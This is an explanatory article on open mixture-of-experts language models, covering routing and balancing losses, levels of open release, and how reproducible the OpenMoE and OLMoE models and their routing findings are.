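# Open mixture-of-experts language models and whether open release makes them reproducible

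## Mixture-of-experts models and what reproducing one requires

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that stores many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any given piece of input. The design has become standard in large language models because it lets a developer enlarge a model without much extra computation per word. Most of the strongest downloadable models now use it. The download usually contains the finished model and little else. A few research groups also published the training data, the code and copies of the model saved partway through training, as with OpenMoE and OLMoE, both from 2024.

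Even if a laboratory publishes everything about an MoE model, whether other people can check what it says about the model depends on the claim. Someone with one graphics card can find out which experts process Python code in a small public model. Finding out whether the same model would have been worse with fewer, larger experts requires training another one, and few outsiders can pay to do that for a large model.

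### From one feed-forward layer to many experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar blocks that change these vectors in two steps. An attention layer mixes information between tokens. Then a feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to lengthen it, typically fourfold, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. The block adds the result to the vector that came in. The numbers in these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and a *dense* model uses all of them for every token.

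An MoE layer puts several feed-forward layers, the experts, in the place of the single one. It also has a router, a small extra matrix that turns the token's vector into one score per expert. In the form that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, took over from earlier work at Google, the layer computes

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{h_j(x)}}$$

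Here $x$ is the token's vector, $N$ is the number of experts, $h_i(x)$ is the router's score for expert $i$, $p_i(x)$ is the routing probability computed from the scores, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The sum runs over the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities.

In a layer with four experts and $k=2$, the router might give experts 1 to 4 the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0 for the token "def" in a Python file. The formula on the right turns these scores into probabilities of 0.24, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.09. Experts 3 and 1 have the highest probabilities, so only they process the token's vector. The layer's output is 0.64 times the output of expert 3 plus 0.24 times the output of expert 1, and the block adds this to the token's old vector. The next token in the file may well go to experts 2 and 4, and the next MoE layer routes each token again with its own router and experts.

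### Less computation, the same memory

A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count, which covers everything it stores, and a smaller active count, which covers only the parameters that process a given token. The model in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) has 64 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them per token, so 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters are active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters for a much larger model, so each token uses about one parameter in twenty.

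The arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters, which hardly changes as experts are added. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because any expert may be used for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, OLMoE takes up about 14 gigabytes, while a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token would fit in under 3. Muse Spark Open needs roughly 1.6 terabytes in the same format, far more than any single graphics processor holds. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) point out in *ST-MoE* that extra experts also increase traffic between memory and processor, and they advised against placing more than one expert on each processor core on their hardware.

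Developers accept the extra memory use because the added parameters improve the model. The best evidence comes from *Slicing and Dicing* by Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), who did over 2,000 training runs on models of up to 6.6 billion total parameters. They held the active parameters fixed and varied everything else. Prediction error kept falling as they added inactive experts, even when the experts' total parameters reached 128 times the active ones. But with only 10 or 20 million active parameters, MoEs did no better than dense models under the standard training budget.

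### Two extra losses

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token. With that loss alone, routers tend to send tokens to only a few experts. Training updates only the experts that receive tokens, so those improve and the others stay as they were. Muennighoff and colleagues call the neglected experts "dead weights" because they take up memory without being used.

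The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty on uneven routing:

$$L_{LB}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

For a batch of tokens, $f_i$ is the fraction that goes to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$. With four experts and $k=2$, every token goes to two experts, so the four fractions add up to 2. In perfect balance, each expert receives half the tokens, which matches the general condition $f_i=k/N$ in *Skywork-MoE* (2024). Each $P_i$ is then 0.25, and the loss is 4 × 4 × (0.5 × 0.25) = 2. If every token in the batch instead has the same router scores as "def" above, experts 1 and 3 get all the tokens, experts 2 and 4 get none, and the loss rises to 4 × (0.24 + 0.64) = 3.52. Developers multiply this loss by a small weight, commonly 0.01, and add it to the main loss. Training then slightly lowers the routing probability of the overloaded experts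 at every step. The loss includes $P_i$ because $f_i$ is based on a count, which provides no gradient for training.

The formula does not fully specify the loss. Fedus and colleagues send each token to one expert, so perfect balance gives a loss of 1. Zoph and colleagues recommend two experts per token, but their printed definition of $f_i$ counts only the token's top-ranked expert, which again gives 1. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses two experts but counts both, which gives 2. The same weight of 0.01 therefore has a stronger effect when both experts are counted. OpenMoE's equation for the total loss also shows no weights. These details can be looked up in the training code, but a reader with only the paper has to guess them.

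Balance matters for the hardware as well. Many implementations give each expert a fixed capacity, equal to an even share of the tokens times a capacity factor such as 1.25. Tokens beyond that capacity skip the layer unchanged. Dropless routing instead processes every token, however uneven the load. A newer balancing method from the Chinese company DeepSeek adjusts a bias on each expert's score after every training step, though Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek still needed a weak load-balancing loss as well.

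The router z-loss deals with numerical trouble. Zoph and colleagues introduced it after finding that large MoE runs often diverged, meaning that the loss suddenly shot up. For $B$ tokens with router scores $x_j$, it is

$$L_{RZ}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j^{(b)}}\Big)^2$$

Routing probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so nothing in the main loss stops all the scores from drifting upward together. This drift causes errors because computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, and the exponentials in the router magnify the rounding. In one example from *ST-MoE*, ten scores equal 128 and an eleventh equals 128.5. A 16-bit format rounds the eleventh down to 128, which lowers its probability from 0.142 to 0.091. The z-loss penalises the drift. For the "def" token above, it is about 6. Raising all four scores by 10 would leave the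 probabilities unchanged but increase the z-loss to about 155.

In the stability experiments in *ST-MoE*, by Zoph and colleagues, four of six baseline runs stayed stable, compared with all three runs that used the z-loss, and model quality rose slightly. This is weak evidence on its own, because if each run had a two-in-three chance of staying stable, all three would do so about 30% of the time. Zoph and colleagues explain that they did not have more runs because small models rarely become unstable and large unstable ones are too expensive to run many times. OpenMoE and OLMoE both adopted the z-loss, OLMoE with the weight of 0.001 that *ST-MoE* recommends.

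### Choices that a dense model does not have

Designing an MoE involves the same choices as designing a dense model, such as width, depth and training recipe, plus many more. Muennighoff and colleagues argue that MoEs therefore need more openness than dense models do.

Mixture-of-experts models differ in the number and size of their experts. Mixtral, a well-known MoE from the French company Mistral, has 8 experts per layer and runs 2 for each token, while OLMoE has 64 small ones and runs 8. Models also differ in whether one expert is shared, meaning that it processes every token. DeepSeek's researchers proposed this, but OLMoE doesn't use it. OpenMoE always runs an ordinary feed-forward layer alongside the experts, and has experts only in every fourth or sixth block. The routing rule can send each token to its best-scoring experts or let each expert take its best-scoring tokens, and it may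 or may not drop tokens that exceed an expert's capacity. The method for balancing load across experts, and its strength, can also vary.

Anyone who downloads the weights can find the number and size of the experts, and the code that runs the model includes its routing rule. But the weights file doesn't include the loss weights, the capacity factor used in training or the random starting values. It also doesn't show plainly whether the experts began as copies of a dense model's feed-forward layer, a shortcut called sparse upcycling. Muennighoff and colleagues note that Qwen2 and reportedly Mixtral used sparse upcycling, and that their developers shared little about the configuration. They also found that even JetMoE and OpenMoE, the most open MoEs before theirs, were released without a description of how the weights were initialised.

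Li and colleagues give partly reassuring evidence on how much these gaps matter. In their runs, the number and size of the experts, which anyone can read off the weights, made most of the difference. Adding a shared expert left results the same or worse. Most balancing settings they tried performed about equally well, and dropless routing brought a small, consistent gain. An outsider who guessed the balancing weight wrong might therefore lose little. But their largest model had 6.6 billion total parameters, and the z-loss was developed in response to instabilities that appear in runs too large for most groups to repeat. A setting that makes no difference at 6 billion parameters could determine whether a run at 800 billion fails, and only groups that have trained at that scale would know.

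### What developers release

Releases of language models fall into rough levels, and each one widens what an outsider can check without training anything.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access only | Answers through a website or programming interface | Behaviour, while the company keeps serving that version |
| Open weights | The trained parameters and code to run them | Also routing and other internal activity of the finished model |
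| Fully open | Also training data, training code and configurations, usually with logs and checkpoints | Also whether test questions were in the training data, and how routing changed during training |
| Open development | All of that, plus plans, predictions, failures and logs while training is under way | Also whether the developers' explanations came before or after the results |

The strongest versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini are available only through paid access. Muse Spark Open and the DeepSeek models have open weights, OLMoE is fully open, and the Marin project practises open development. Names for these levels of openness vary. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes training a small model for under $5,090, uses "open-recipe" for what others call fully open or open source, and includes OLMoE in that group.

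The difference between open weights and a fully open release matters even to people who never intend to train a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues this using the example of test contamination. If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score may reflect memorization, and nobody can rule that out without access to the data.

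The best-known attempt to define open-source AI formally is the Open Source AI Definition, produced by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Version 1.0, published in October 2024, requires a developer to release the parameters, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information", meaning enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". A developer can meet the definition without releasing the training data itself (BigDATAwire, 2024). The definition includes checkpoints only as an example of what a release might contain.

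The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sort training data by what the law allows. Developers must share data that anyone may reshare, say where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail data that they cannot pass on, such as medical records. Critics wanted developers to release all of the data, arguing that anything less compromises reproducibility. The Initiative replied that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from medicine, and conceded that its definition of open-source AI "doesn't mandate full reproducibility". Volunteers who tested existing models against the definition found that Pythia and OLMo, two dense research models, met it, while Mixtral and Llama 2 did not.

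The Initiative's position is reasonable for software that people want to modify, but it falls short for checking claims. Two skilled people working from the same description of a private dataset will collect different data, so if their models differ from the original, the cause could be the data or an error in the original claim. "Fully open" is a stricter standard because it includes the data.

### Reanalysis, retraining and replication

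The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) uses nearly the same definitions. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), another team reproduces a result when it uses the original team's artifacts, and replicates it when it develops its own. ACM used the two words the other way round before May 2020, so the terms in older computing papers can mislead.

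Language models need a finer division, because "the authors' own artifacts" can mean a finished model or the materials needed to train one. Suppose the developers of an MoE report that expert 12 in some layer specialises in computer code. *Reanalysis* means running new measurements on the released files, such as counting how often the router picks expert 12 for code and for prose. *Retraining* means training the model again from the released recipe and comparing the result with the original. *Independent replication* means testing whether code experts also emerge in a different model, with other data, training code or random seed. The experts in a layer start out interchangeable and nothing ties a number to a subject, so replicators must look for any expert that behaves similarly, whatever its number.

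If the developers also claim that code experts emerged because the experts were small, none of this is enough to test the claim. Testing it requires an ablation, which compares training runs that differ in one choice.

More thorough checks require far more computation, even in a tiny project. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study that compares language models with recordings of brain activity, includes files for three levels of checking. Recomputing the published statistics takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Rerunning the measurements on the released models requires a GPU. Retraining takes 10 to 11 hours per model on one GPU, plus up to 6 hours to prepare the text, and the results do not match bit for bit across machines.

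That mismatch is general, because in many cases the National Academies expect a reproduction to agree almost bit for bit, and language model training normally cannot deliver that. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of adding, and different chips add in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that someone who follows the exact recipe still ends up with slightly different weights. They consider this a security problem too, because a developer could slip a few malicious examples into the data and no outsider could prove that the published weights did not come from the published recipe. At the company Gensyn, they wrote arithmetic routines that round identically on all common hardware and used them to train a dense model with 1.6 billion parameters. Volunteers can each replay single steps of that run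 and compare the results exactly.

For everyone else, a retraining succeeds when the new model behaves like the original within a chosen tolerance. Prediction error is a good measure of this, since Li and colleagues trained with five random seeds and found almost no spread in it, while scores on downstream tasks varied more. A retrained model that misses the original benchmark score by a point may therefore differ only because of its seed, but a clear miss in prediction error needs an explanation.

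### Missing information and missing compute

The reproducibility gap is the difference between what a model's developers can verify and what outsiders can. It can arise because outsiders lack information, or because they have all the information but lack the computers.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 model releases from 17 families on 24 yes-or-no questions about pretraining, the main training stage, such as whether the documents give the data sources or the compute. Open-weight releases averaged 5.2 out of 24, with none above 10, while fully open ones averaged 16.1, with none below 14. Part of that gap comes from the method, since Islam and Zaman sorted models into the two groups partly by whether data and code were available, and some of the 24 questions cover the same thing. None of the 27 open-weight releases included the training code or the means to rebuild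 the data. Mixtral and its dense sibling, Mistral 7B, each scored 1, and DeepSeek's releases fell from 6 to 3 over time. The fully open models had gaps too. Only two of the 41 releases reported the compute of the final training run in enough detail to get credit, and OLMo 3 lost a point on this that OLMo 2 had earned.

Missing compute is easier to estimate. Researchers count it in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the common rule is

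$$\text{training FLOPs}\approx 6\times N_{\text{active}}\times D$$

where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the network, which makes 2 operations, and the backward pass that works out the updates costs about twice as much again. That rule was for dense models. For an MoE the active count goes in, since idle experts do no arithmetic. Muennighoff and colleagues round OLMoE to 1 billion active parameters and 5 trillion tokens and get 3 × 10²². With the unrounded 1.3 billion the answer is about 4 × 10²², and anyone who put in the total of 6.9 billion by mistake would overstate it fivefold.

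The rule is as much a convention as a measurement. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares versions that leave out the table of token vectors, include it, or add the computation for attention, and the trends from the same training data change with the version. Errors of this size hardly matter for judging who could afford a run. OLMoE, a small model by current standards, was trained on ten thousand times as many tokens as each model in the brain study.

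The rule also covers only the successful run, not any runs before it. A team with the complete training recipe can go straight to that run, but a team with only the weights must first find workable settings for everything the developers left out. Each guess requires a trial run, so missing information increases the compute needed.

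## OpenMoE and its findings on routing

OpenMoE's developers could supply information that other researchers lacked, but not compute, which they had to borrow themselves. Xue and colleagues worked at the National University of Singapore, the University of Edinburgh and ETH Zurich. On the project's page, they describe themselves as a small student team that would rather share everything than compete for the best model. They started in mid-2023 and released their first checkpoints, with data and code, that August. In a note published at the time, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2023) presented the partly trained models as an invitation for others to join in. The main model finished training in November 2023, and the paper followed in early 2024.

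### The models and their design

The release contains three sizes of model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters, without the token table | Blocks with experts | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE-Base | 0.65 billion | 0.14 billion | 3 of 12 | 128 billion |
| OpenMoE-8B | 8.7 billion | 2.1 billion | 4 of 24 | 1.1 trillion |
| OpenMoE-34B | 34 billion | 6.0 billion | 8 of 32 | 200 billion |

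The team used the base model only for debugging. They released five intermediate checkpoints of the main 8B model, one every 200 billion tokens up to 1 trillion. They also fine-tuned a chat version on users' conversations with GPT-4. The 8B model needs about 23 gigabytes of memory in a 16-bit format, so it can run on one large graphics card.

The two larger models have 32 experts in each MoE layer and run two of them per token. Routing takes computation of its own, and earlier work on image models had found that experts in every block were a poor trade, which is why only every fourth or sixth block has them. The always-active feed-forward network in those blocks adds its output to that of the experts:

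$$x \leftarrow x+\mathrm{FFN}(\bar{x})+\mathrm{MoE}(\bar{x})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the token's vector after rescaling. A token that gets no expert therefore still passes through one feed-forward network.

The team trained OpenMoE on 64 to 512 TPU v3 chips, depending on how many were available. Google lent them the chips through its TPU Research Cloud. Each core had only 16 gigabytes of memory, so the team used Adafactor, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) that needs less memory than the usual AdamW. They had tried AdamW, but the loss often stopped being a valid number, and they did not have the resources for the trial runs needed to find settings that worked.

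The paper's appendix gives the loss weights missing from its main equation, which are 0.01 for load balancing and 0.0001 for the router z-loss. The z-loss weight is a tenth of what *ST-MoE* recommends. The batch size, sequence length and number of steps listed for the 8B model multiply to about 2.1 trillion tokens, twice the stated total, although the same calculation gives the right total for the base model. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of code late in training, 15% in one place and 20% in another. The released training scripts could resolve both discrepancies.

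### What went wrong in training

Xue and colleagues thought that training on code would make a better language model because code is precise and would improve step-by-step reasoning. Half of their first data mix came from The Stack, a public collection of source code. The other half came from RedPajama, an open re-creation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model that also includes some code. In total, 52.25% of the tokens were code, compared with 4.5% for LLaMA.

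They also trained the model on a mixture of tasks called UL2, rather than only on predicting the next token. In half of the examples, it read the first half of a text and predicted the rest. In the others, it filled in hidden stretches averaging 3, 8 or 64 tokens, which resembles completing code in an editor.

Training on code and using the gap-filling part of UL2 had both looked good in ablations on the base model. The ablations measured the percentage of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The full recipe scored 1.4, compared with 0.7 without code, 0.0 without gap-filling, and 0.1 for a dense model. These scores are all so close to zero that the differences mean little. Xue and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to larger models and say they lacked the compute to check.

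With the UL2 training objective, OpenMoE's 8B model learned quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. The team suggests this may be because filling in gaps in text stays too easy. After 780 billion tokens, they went back to ordinary next-token prediction and cut code to 15% of the training data. Prediction accuracy dropped sharply at the switch because the new task was harder and the data contained fewer easy code tokens.

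The finished 8B model got 26.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would get 25%, after seeing five worked examples. This is one of the few claims in the paper that an outside team has directly rechecked. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the released weights on the same exam and got 27.4%. The gaps were larger on some other tests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they measured 63.3%, while Xue and colleagues had reported 74.2%. On the easier ARC science questions, they measured 50.6%, against a reported 64.1%. The two teams may have prompted the model differently, which anyone could check using the released weights.

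It is harder to establish why the model did so badly on MMLU. Xue and colleagues think the large share of code in its training data hurt its performance on text. That is plausible, but the team changed the data and the training task at the same time, and there is no second 8B model trained on less code from the start, so only a new training run could separate the two effects.

The 8B model scored 32.7% on TriviaQA, against 29.7% for OpenLLaMA-3B, a dense model with more active parameters and about as many training tokens. Xue and colleagues conclude that MoEs perform better for the same compute. The comparison only weakly supports this, because another team trained OpenLLaMA on different data with a different tokenizer. The base model and its dense counterpart provide the controlled comparison. The team released both, so outsiders can evaluate them again, but neither model is good enough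 for the result to matter much.

The 34B model stopped at 200 billion tokens because the team had no compute for more. Its training data was 35% code, and it used UL2 only for the first 50 billion tokens. It still reached 31.3% on TriviaQA with roughly half the training computation of the 8B model. That may reflect its size or its better recipe, and the released files aren't enough to separate those effects either.

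### Routing by token identity

OpenMoE's routing analysis has stayed relevant longer than its models. To find out what the experts specialised in, Xue and colleagues sorted text into groups and measured the share of each group's tokens that went to each of the 32 experts. Most of their plots show the third of the 8B model's four MoE layers.

The OpenMoE paper first examines whether experts specialised by subject. There was little visible difference between the routing profiles of book text and code, although expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more book text. Four programming languages also had similar routing profiles. Natural languages differed more, with Chinese going disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean to expert 14.

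Grouping by the token itself gave much sharper profiles. Nearly all occurrences of "ed" went to the same few experts, whether the token ended "preferred" or "led". The token "an" was routed the same way whether it was a whole word or the start of "another". Xue and colleagues named this *context-independent specialisation*, meaning that the router assigns a token mainly by its identity rather than by the surrounding text.

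This also accounts for the weaker patterns. The tokens that expert 31 received most often include "can", "will" and "would", and the list for expert 30 includes "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 looked a little like a code expert because "=" and the newline, which are common in code and mathematics, rank high on its list. Routing differs between languages for the same reason, since they mostly use different tokens in OpenMoE's tokenizer.

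Seven hand-picked tokens may not be representative, so the team also measured how unevenly occurrences were spread across the experts for every token that appeared more than 128 times. Most tokens were spread unevenly, and more unevenly than positions in the text were. This is good evidence that a token's identity affects its routing. It is weaker evidence that context doesn't, because if a token always goes to one of three experts, context could still determine which one. A direct test holds the token fixed and changes the text around it.

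Later studies of other models have had different results. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, found that routing in a newer Qwen model depends mostly on token identity in the earliest layers and more on context in the middle ones. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports that the same word activates different experts in different contexts in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and attributes OpenMoE's token-based routing to too little training. Hayashi and colleagues also fault OpenMoE for showing a single layer, but the conference version of the OpenMoE paper compares all four MoE layers for "an" and "ed" and finds no pattern across them. The comparison makes OpenMoE look more unusual. Its first MoE layer is in the sixth block, after six rounds of attention have mixed in the context, and token identity still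 decided the routing there.

Xue and colleagues found the same token-based routing in DeepSeek-MoE, which its developers trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. They suspect that sparse upcycling explains the difference, because the dense model behind Mixtral already represented meaning well, which would make the router less likely to sort by token. Testing this would take two training runs that differ only in whether they start from scratch or from a dense model.

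### Routing settles early

Xue and colleagues also used the intermediate checkpoints to plot the expert shares for "ed" and "an" at 200, 400, 600 and 800 billion tokens and at 1 trillion. The five profiles are nearly identical. The last two come after the switch of data and training task at 780 billion tokens, so even that large change barely affected the routing of these tokens.

The team calls this *early routing learning* and infers that the router learned its assignments during warm-up, the first 10,000 of 500,000 steps. The checkpoints can't confirm this, because the first was saved after 200 billion tokens, close to a fifth of training, and the routing could have settled at any point before then. Xue and colleagues had not expected it to settle so soon and, with limited storage, kept no earlier copies. Finding out when it settled would take a new run that saved its weights often.

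*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports runs of that kind on much smaller models. It compares checkpoints only 200 steps apart and measures the fraction of unseen tokens whose top-ranked expert stayed the same. Routing became rigid early in training, and slightly more so when the training data repeated. Because the models, data and code all differ from OpenMoE's, this is an independent replication. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw routing settle early in OLMoE.

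Xue and colleagues suggest that once one expert has handled "ed" for a while, any other expert would handle it badly, so sending it elsewhere would raise the loss and training would push the router back to the first expert. This is a reasonable guess, but checkpoints can't confirm it. An experimenter would have to intervene during training, for example by shuffling the assignments and seeing whether the old ones came back.

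In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the released OpenMoE checkpoints, along with those from two other fully open MoE families, to track individual neurons, the single units of each expert's feed-forward network. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the layer's output. The ranking of whole experts stayed fairly stable between neighbouring checkpoints, while the ranking of neurons kept shifting, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. During fine-tuning the neuron rankings barely changed, with correlations above 0.99. So routing that becomes fixed early doesn't mean that the experts have stopped learning.

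### Full experts and lost tokens

OpenMoE's third finding is that the tokens left out of an expert come late in the text. Each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, and it fills in the order they appear.

In a layer with four experts that sends each token to two of them, eight tokens from a shopping list (newline, hyphen, "2", "eggs", newline, hyphen, "3", "pears") make 16 assignments, so an equal share is 4 per expert. A capacity factor of 1.25 raises the limit to 5. If the router sends newlines, hyphens and digits to expert 1 as one of their two choices, six tokens are assigned to it. The first five fill it, leaving no room for the "3". The remaining ten assignments are spread over the other three experts and fit.

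The "3" still passes through its second expert and the always-active feed-forward network, but it misses the expert trained most on digits. Dropping a hyphen instead would have done less harm. However, the limit admits tokens in order of position, and the "3" came later. In OpenMoE's full sequences of 2,048 tokens, an equal share is 128 tokens per expert, so tokens start being dropped only well into a text. Routing by token identity makes the problem worse because every newline takes up space in the same experts.

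Xue and colleagues measured the share of tokens dropped at each position. On RedPajama and The Stack, it stayed small even beyond position 1,500. On translated TED talks and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test conversations, later tokens were often dropped. They named this *drop-towards-the-end*.

Instruction data lost more tokens because the load-balancing loss evens out the load for the mix of tokens in the pretraining data. Conversations have a different mix, so some experts overflow while others have spare capacity. The routing had also stopped changing before fine-tuning, and training on about 58,000 conversations barely changed the drop rates, which fits the second finding.

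The team blames token dropping for the chat model's weak second turns. On MT-Bench the model averaged 4.69 on the first turn, better than the dense models in the comparison, and 3.26 on the second, a loss of 1.43 points. Dense models drop no tokens, yet TinyLLaMA lost 1.54 points between the turns, OpenLLaMA 0.74 and GPT-J 0.16. Small chat models can therefore do much worse on a second turn even without a capacity limit. An outsider could measure how much the limit matters here without any training, by running the released chat model with the limit on and off and scoring the answers.

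OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE use dropless routing, so they lose no tokens in normal use. When Xue and colleagues added an artificial capacity limit to Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, both lost many tokens late in the sequence, which shows that the load in those models is uneven too. Without the limit, the uneven load slows the models instead, because some processors wait for others. Xue and colleagues argue that dropless methods stop working well when a model is so large that each graphics processor holds a single expert, and that capacity limits will remain useful there.

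### The proposed remedies

Section 5 of the paper lists what the team would do differently. They would make code about 30% of the training data, though they say they don't know the ideal share precisely and that finding it would be extremely expensive. They would also choose the tokenizer more carefully. Theirs has 256,000 entries, which helped a great deal with some languages. It encoded a sample of Arabic in about a third as many tokens as LLaMA's tokenizer, but it needed slightly more tokens than LLaMA's for code. Because the training data contained little text in most languages, much of the computation spent scoring the entries was wasted.

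Two proposals follow from the routing findings. If the router assigns tokens by identity and settles during warm-up, a developer could remove it after warm-up and keep the assignments as a fixed table. Researchers had already gotten promising results by assigning tokens to experts with a fixed hash function. The feed-forward layers could also read the block's input directly, without waiting for attention, which would let the hardware handle attention and the traffic between experts at the same time.

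To reduce token dropping, the OpenMoE paper suggests mixing conversations into the pretraining data during warm-up, so that the router learns to balance them while its assignments can still change. To prevent context-independent routing, it suggests training a dense model on about 20% of the tokens, upcycling it into an MoE, and training the MoE on the rest.

Apart from the share of code, none of these ideas went into the released models, so testing each of the others requires a training run. The first is the riskiest because context seems to affect routing in newer models, and removing the router would remove their ability to route by context. Testing the conversation mix would take less compute, and a small model would probably be enough because the drop rate is easy to measure. But developers who can use dropless routing have no reason to try the mix.

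### Retraining OpenMoE now

Xue and colleagues say their model can be fully reproduced from the open code and data. A new run of the 8B model would take about 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs, around a third of what OLMoE took, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. The data has changed since 2023, which is a larger obstacle than the compute.

RedPajama's books came partly from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. A staff member at Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, disabled the books download over reported copyright infringement (polinaeterna, *defunct book subset*). Books made up 2.25% of OpenMoE's data before the switch and 6.5% after it, or roughly 38 billion of the 1.1 trillion tokens. The Stack also changes, because programmers can ask for their code to be removed, and the terms in the *Dataset Card for The Stack* require users to move to the newest permitted version. Someone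 who follows those terms today may have to train on different files from those the team used.

The software also makes OpenMoE harder to reproduce. The original code runs on TPUs. A GPU version exists, but according to the project's page, users had trouble getting it to converge, meaning that training did not settle to a good loss. If a retrained model came out worse than the original, the cause could be the missing books, the revised code files or the GPU version. The released checkpoints would only help to show when the two runs diverged.

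## OLMoE's release and its training experiments

OLMoE appeared in September 2024, the same year as the OpenMoE paper, from a much better equipped team. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, developed it with the company Contextual AI and researchers from the University of Washington and Princeton. Ai2 had already trained the fully open dense OLMo models, so the team started with working code and cleaned data. They also had enough GPUs to train pairs of models at close to full size and compare them, which Xue and colleagues did not.

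### What Ai2 published

Muennighoff and colleagues released the weights, training data, code, logs and 244 checkpoints, one every 5,000 training steps. Each step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so the checkpoints are 21 billion tokens apart, compared with 200 billion for OpenMoE.

Developers often finish training with *annealing*, a short phase in which the learning rate (the size of each weight update) falls to zero. The OLMoE team annealed the copy of the model saved at step 1,200,000 over 100 billion tokens, and also continued the ordinary run to step 1,220,000. Anyone can download both final models, along with chat models fine-tuned from each.

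The training data, OLMoE-Mix, has seven sources.

| Source | Kind of text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Filtered web pages | 3,860 |
| StarCoder | Code | 101 |
| peS2o | Scientific papers | 57.2 |
| arXiv | Scientific papers | 21.1 |
| OpenWebMath | Web pages about mathematics | 12.7 |
| Algebraic Stack | Mathematical proofs and code | 12.6 |
| English Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Reference works | 3.7 |
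| Total | | 4,060 |

Web pages account for 95% of the tokens in OLMoE's training data and code for 2.5%, whereas more than half of OpenMoE's first mix was code. The team deleted documents that repeated the same short string 32 or more times in a row, and code from GitHub projects with fewer than two stars. They trained the model on 5.13 trillion tokens, using all the data once and about a quarter of it twice.

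Ai2 hosts OLMoE's finished training data mix itself, under a licence that lets anyone reshare it with attribution, whereas OpenMoE's data depends on other people's collections. While Ai2's copy stays up, anyone retraining OLMoE can use the same text.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared what the developers of 14 MoEs had released. All 14 had downloadable weights, but five were under custom licences that are not open-source. Only OpenMoE and OLMoE came with their full training data or the means to rebuild it, and only OLMoE came with logs. OpenMoE had 6 checkpoints, and the twelve models other than OpenMoE and OLMoE had one each. The comparison ranks its creators' own model, OLMoE, first, but readers can check every entry.

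The released files also resolve ambiguities in the paper. The appendix lists a peak learning rate of 0.0004, describes the annealing as starting from 0.0005, and records in its change log a correction of the peak to 0.00004. Someone working only from the paper would have to choose among values that differ more than tenfold, but the training configuration is public. The main text and the appendix also contradict each other on whether the team kept the load-balancing loss during fine-tuning, and Ai2 released models fine-tuned with and without it. The file history on the download page, Ai2's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0924*, shows that the files themselves later needed a fix to the load-balancing coefficient, which matters to anyone who trains the model further.

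### The model and its scores

Each of OLMoE's 16 blocks has 64 experts, 8 of them active for each token. Unlike OpenMoE's blocks, they have no ordinary feed-forward network alongside the experts. Each expert is small, shortening a token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 1,024 before restoring its length, whereas the feed-forward layer in Ai2's comparable dense model lengthens the vector to 8,192 numbers. Ai2 trained OLMoE on 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about ten days.

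The team tested it against other models of the time, running all the evaluations themselves. These are some of the scores on the MMLU exam, after five worked examples:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 32.1 |
| DCLM-1B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 48.5 |
| OLMoE | 1.3 | 6.9 | 54.1 |
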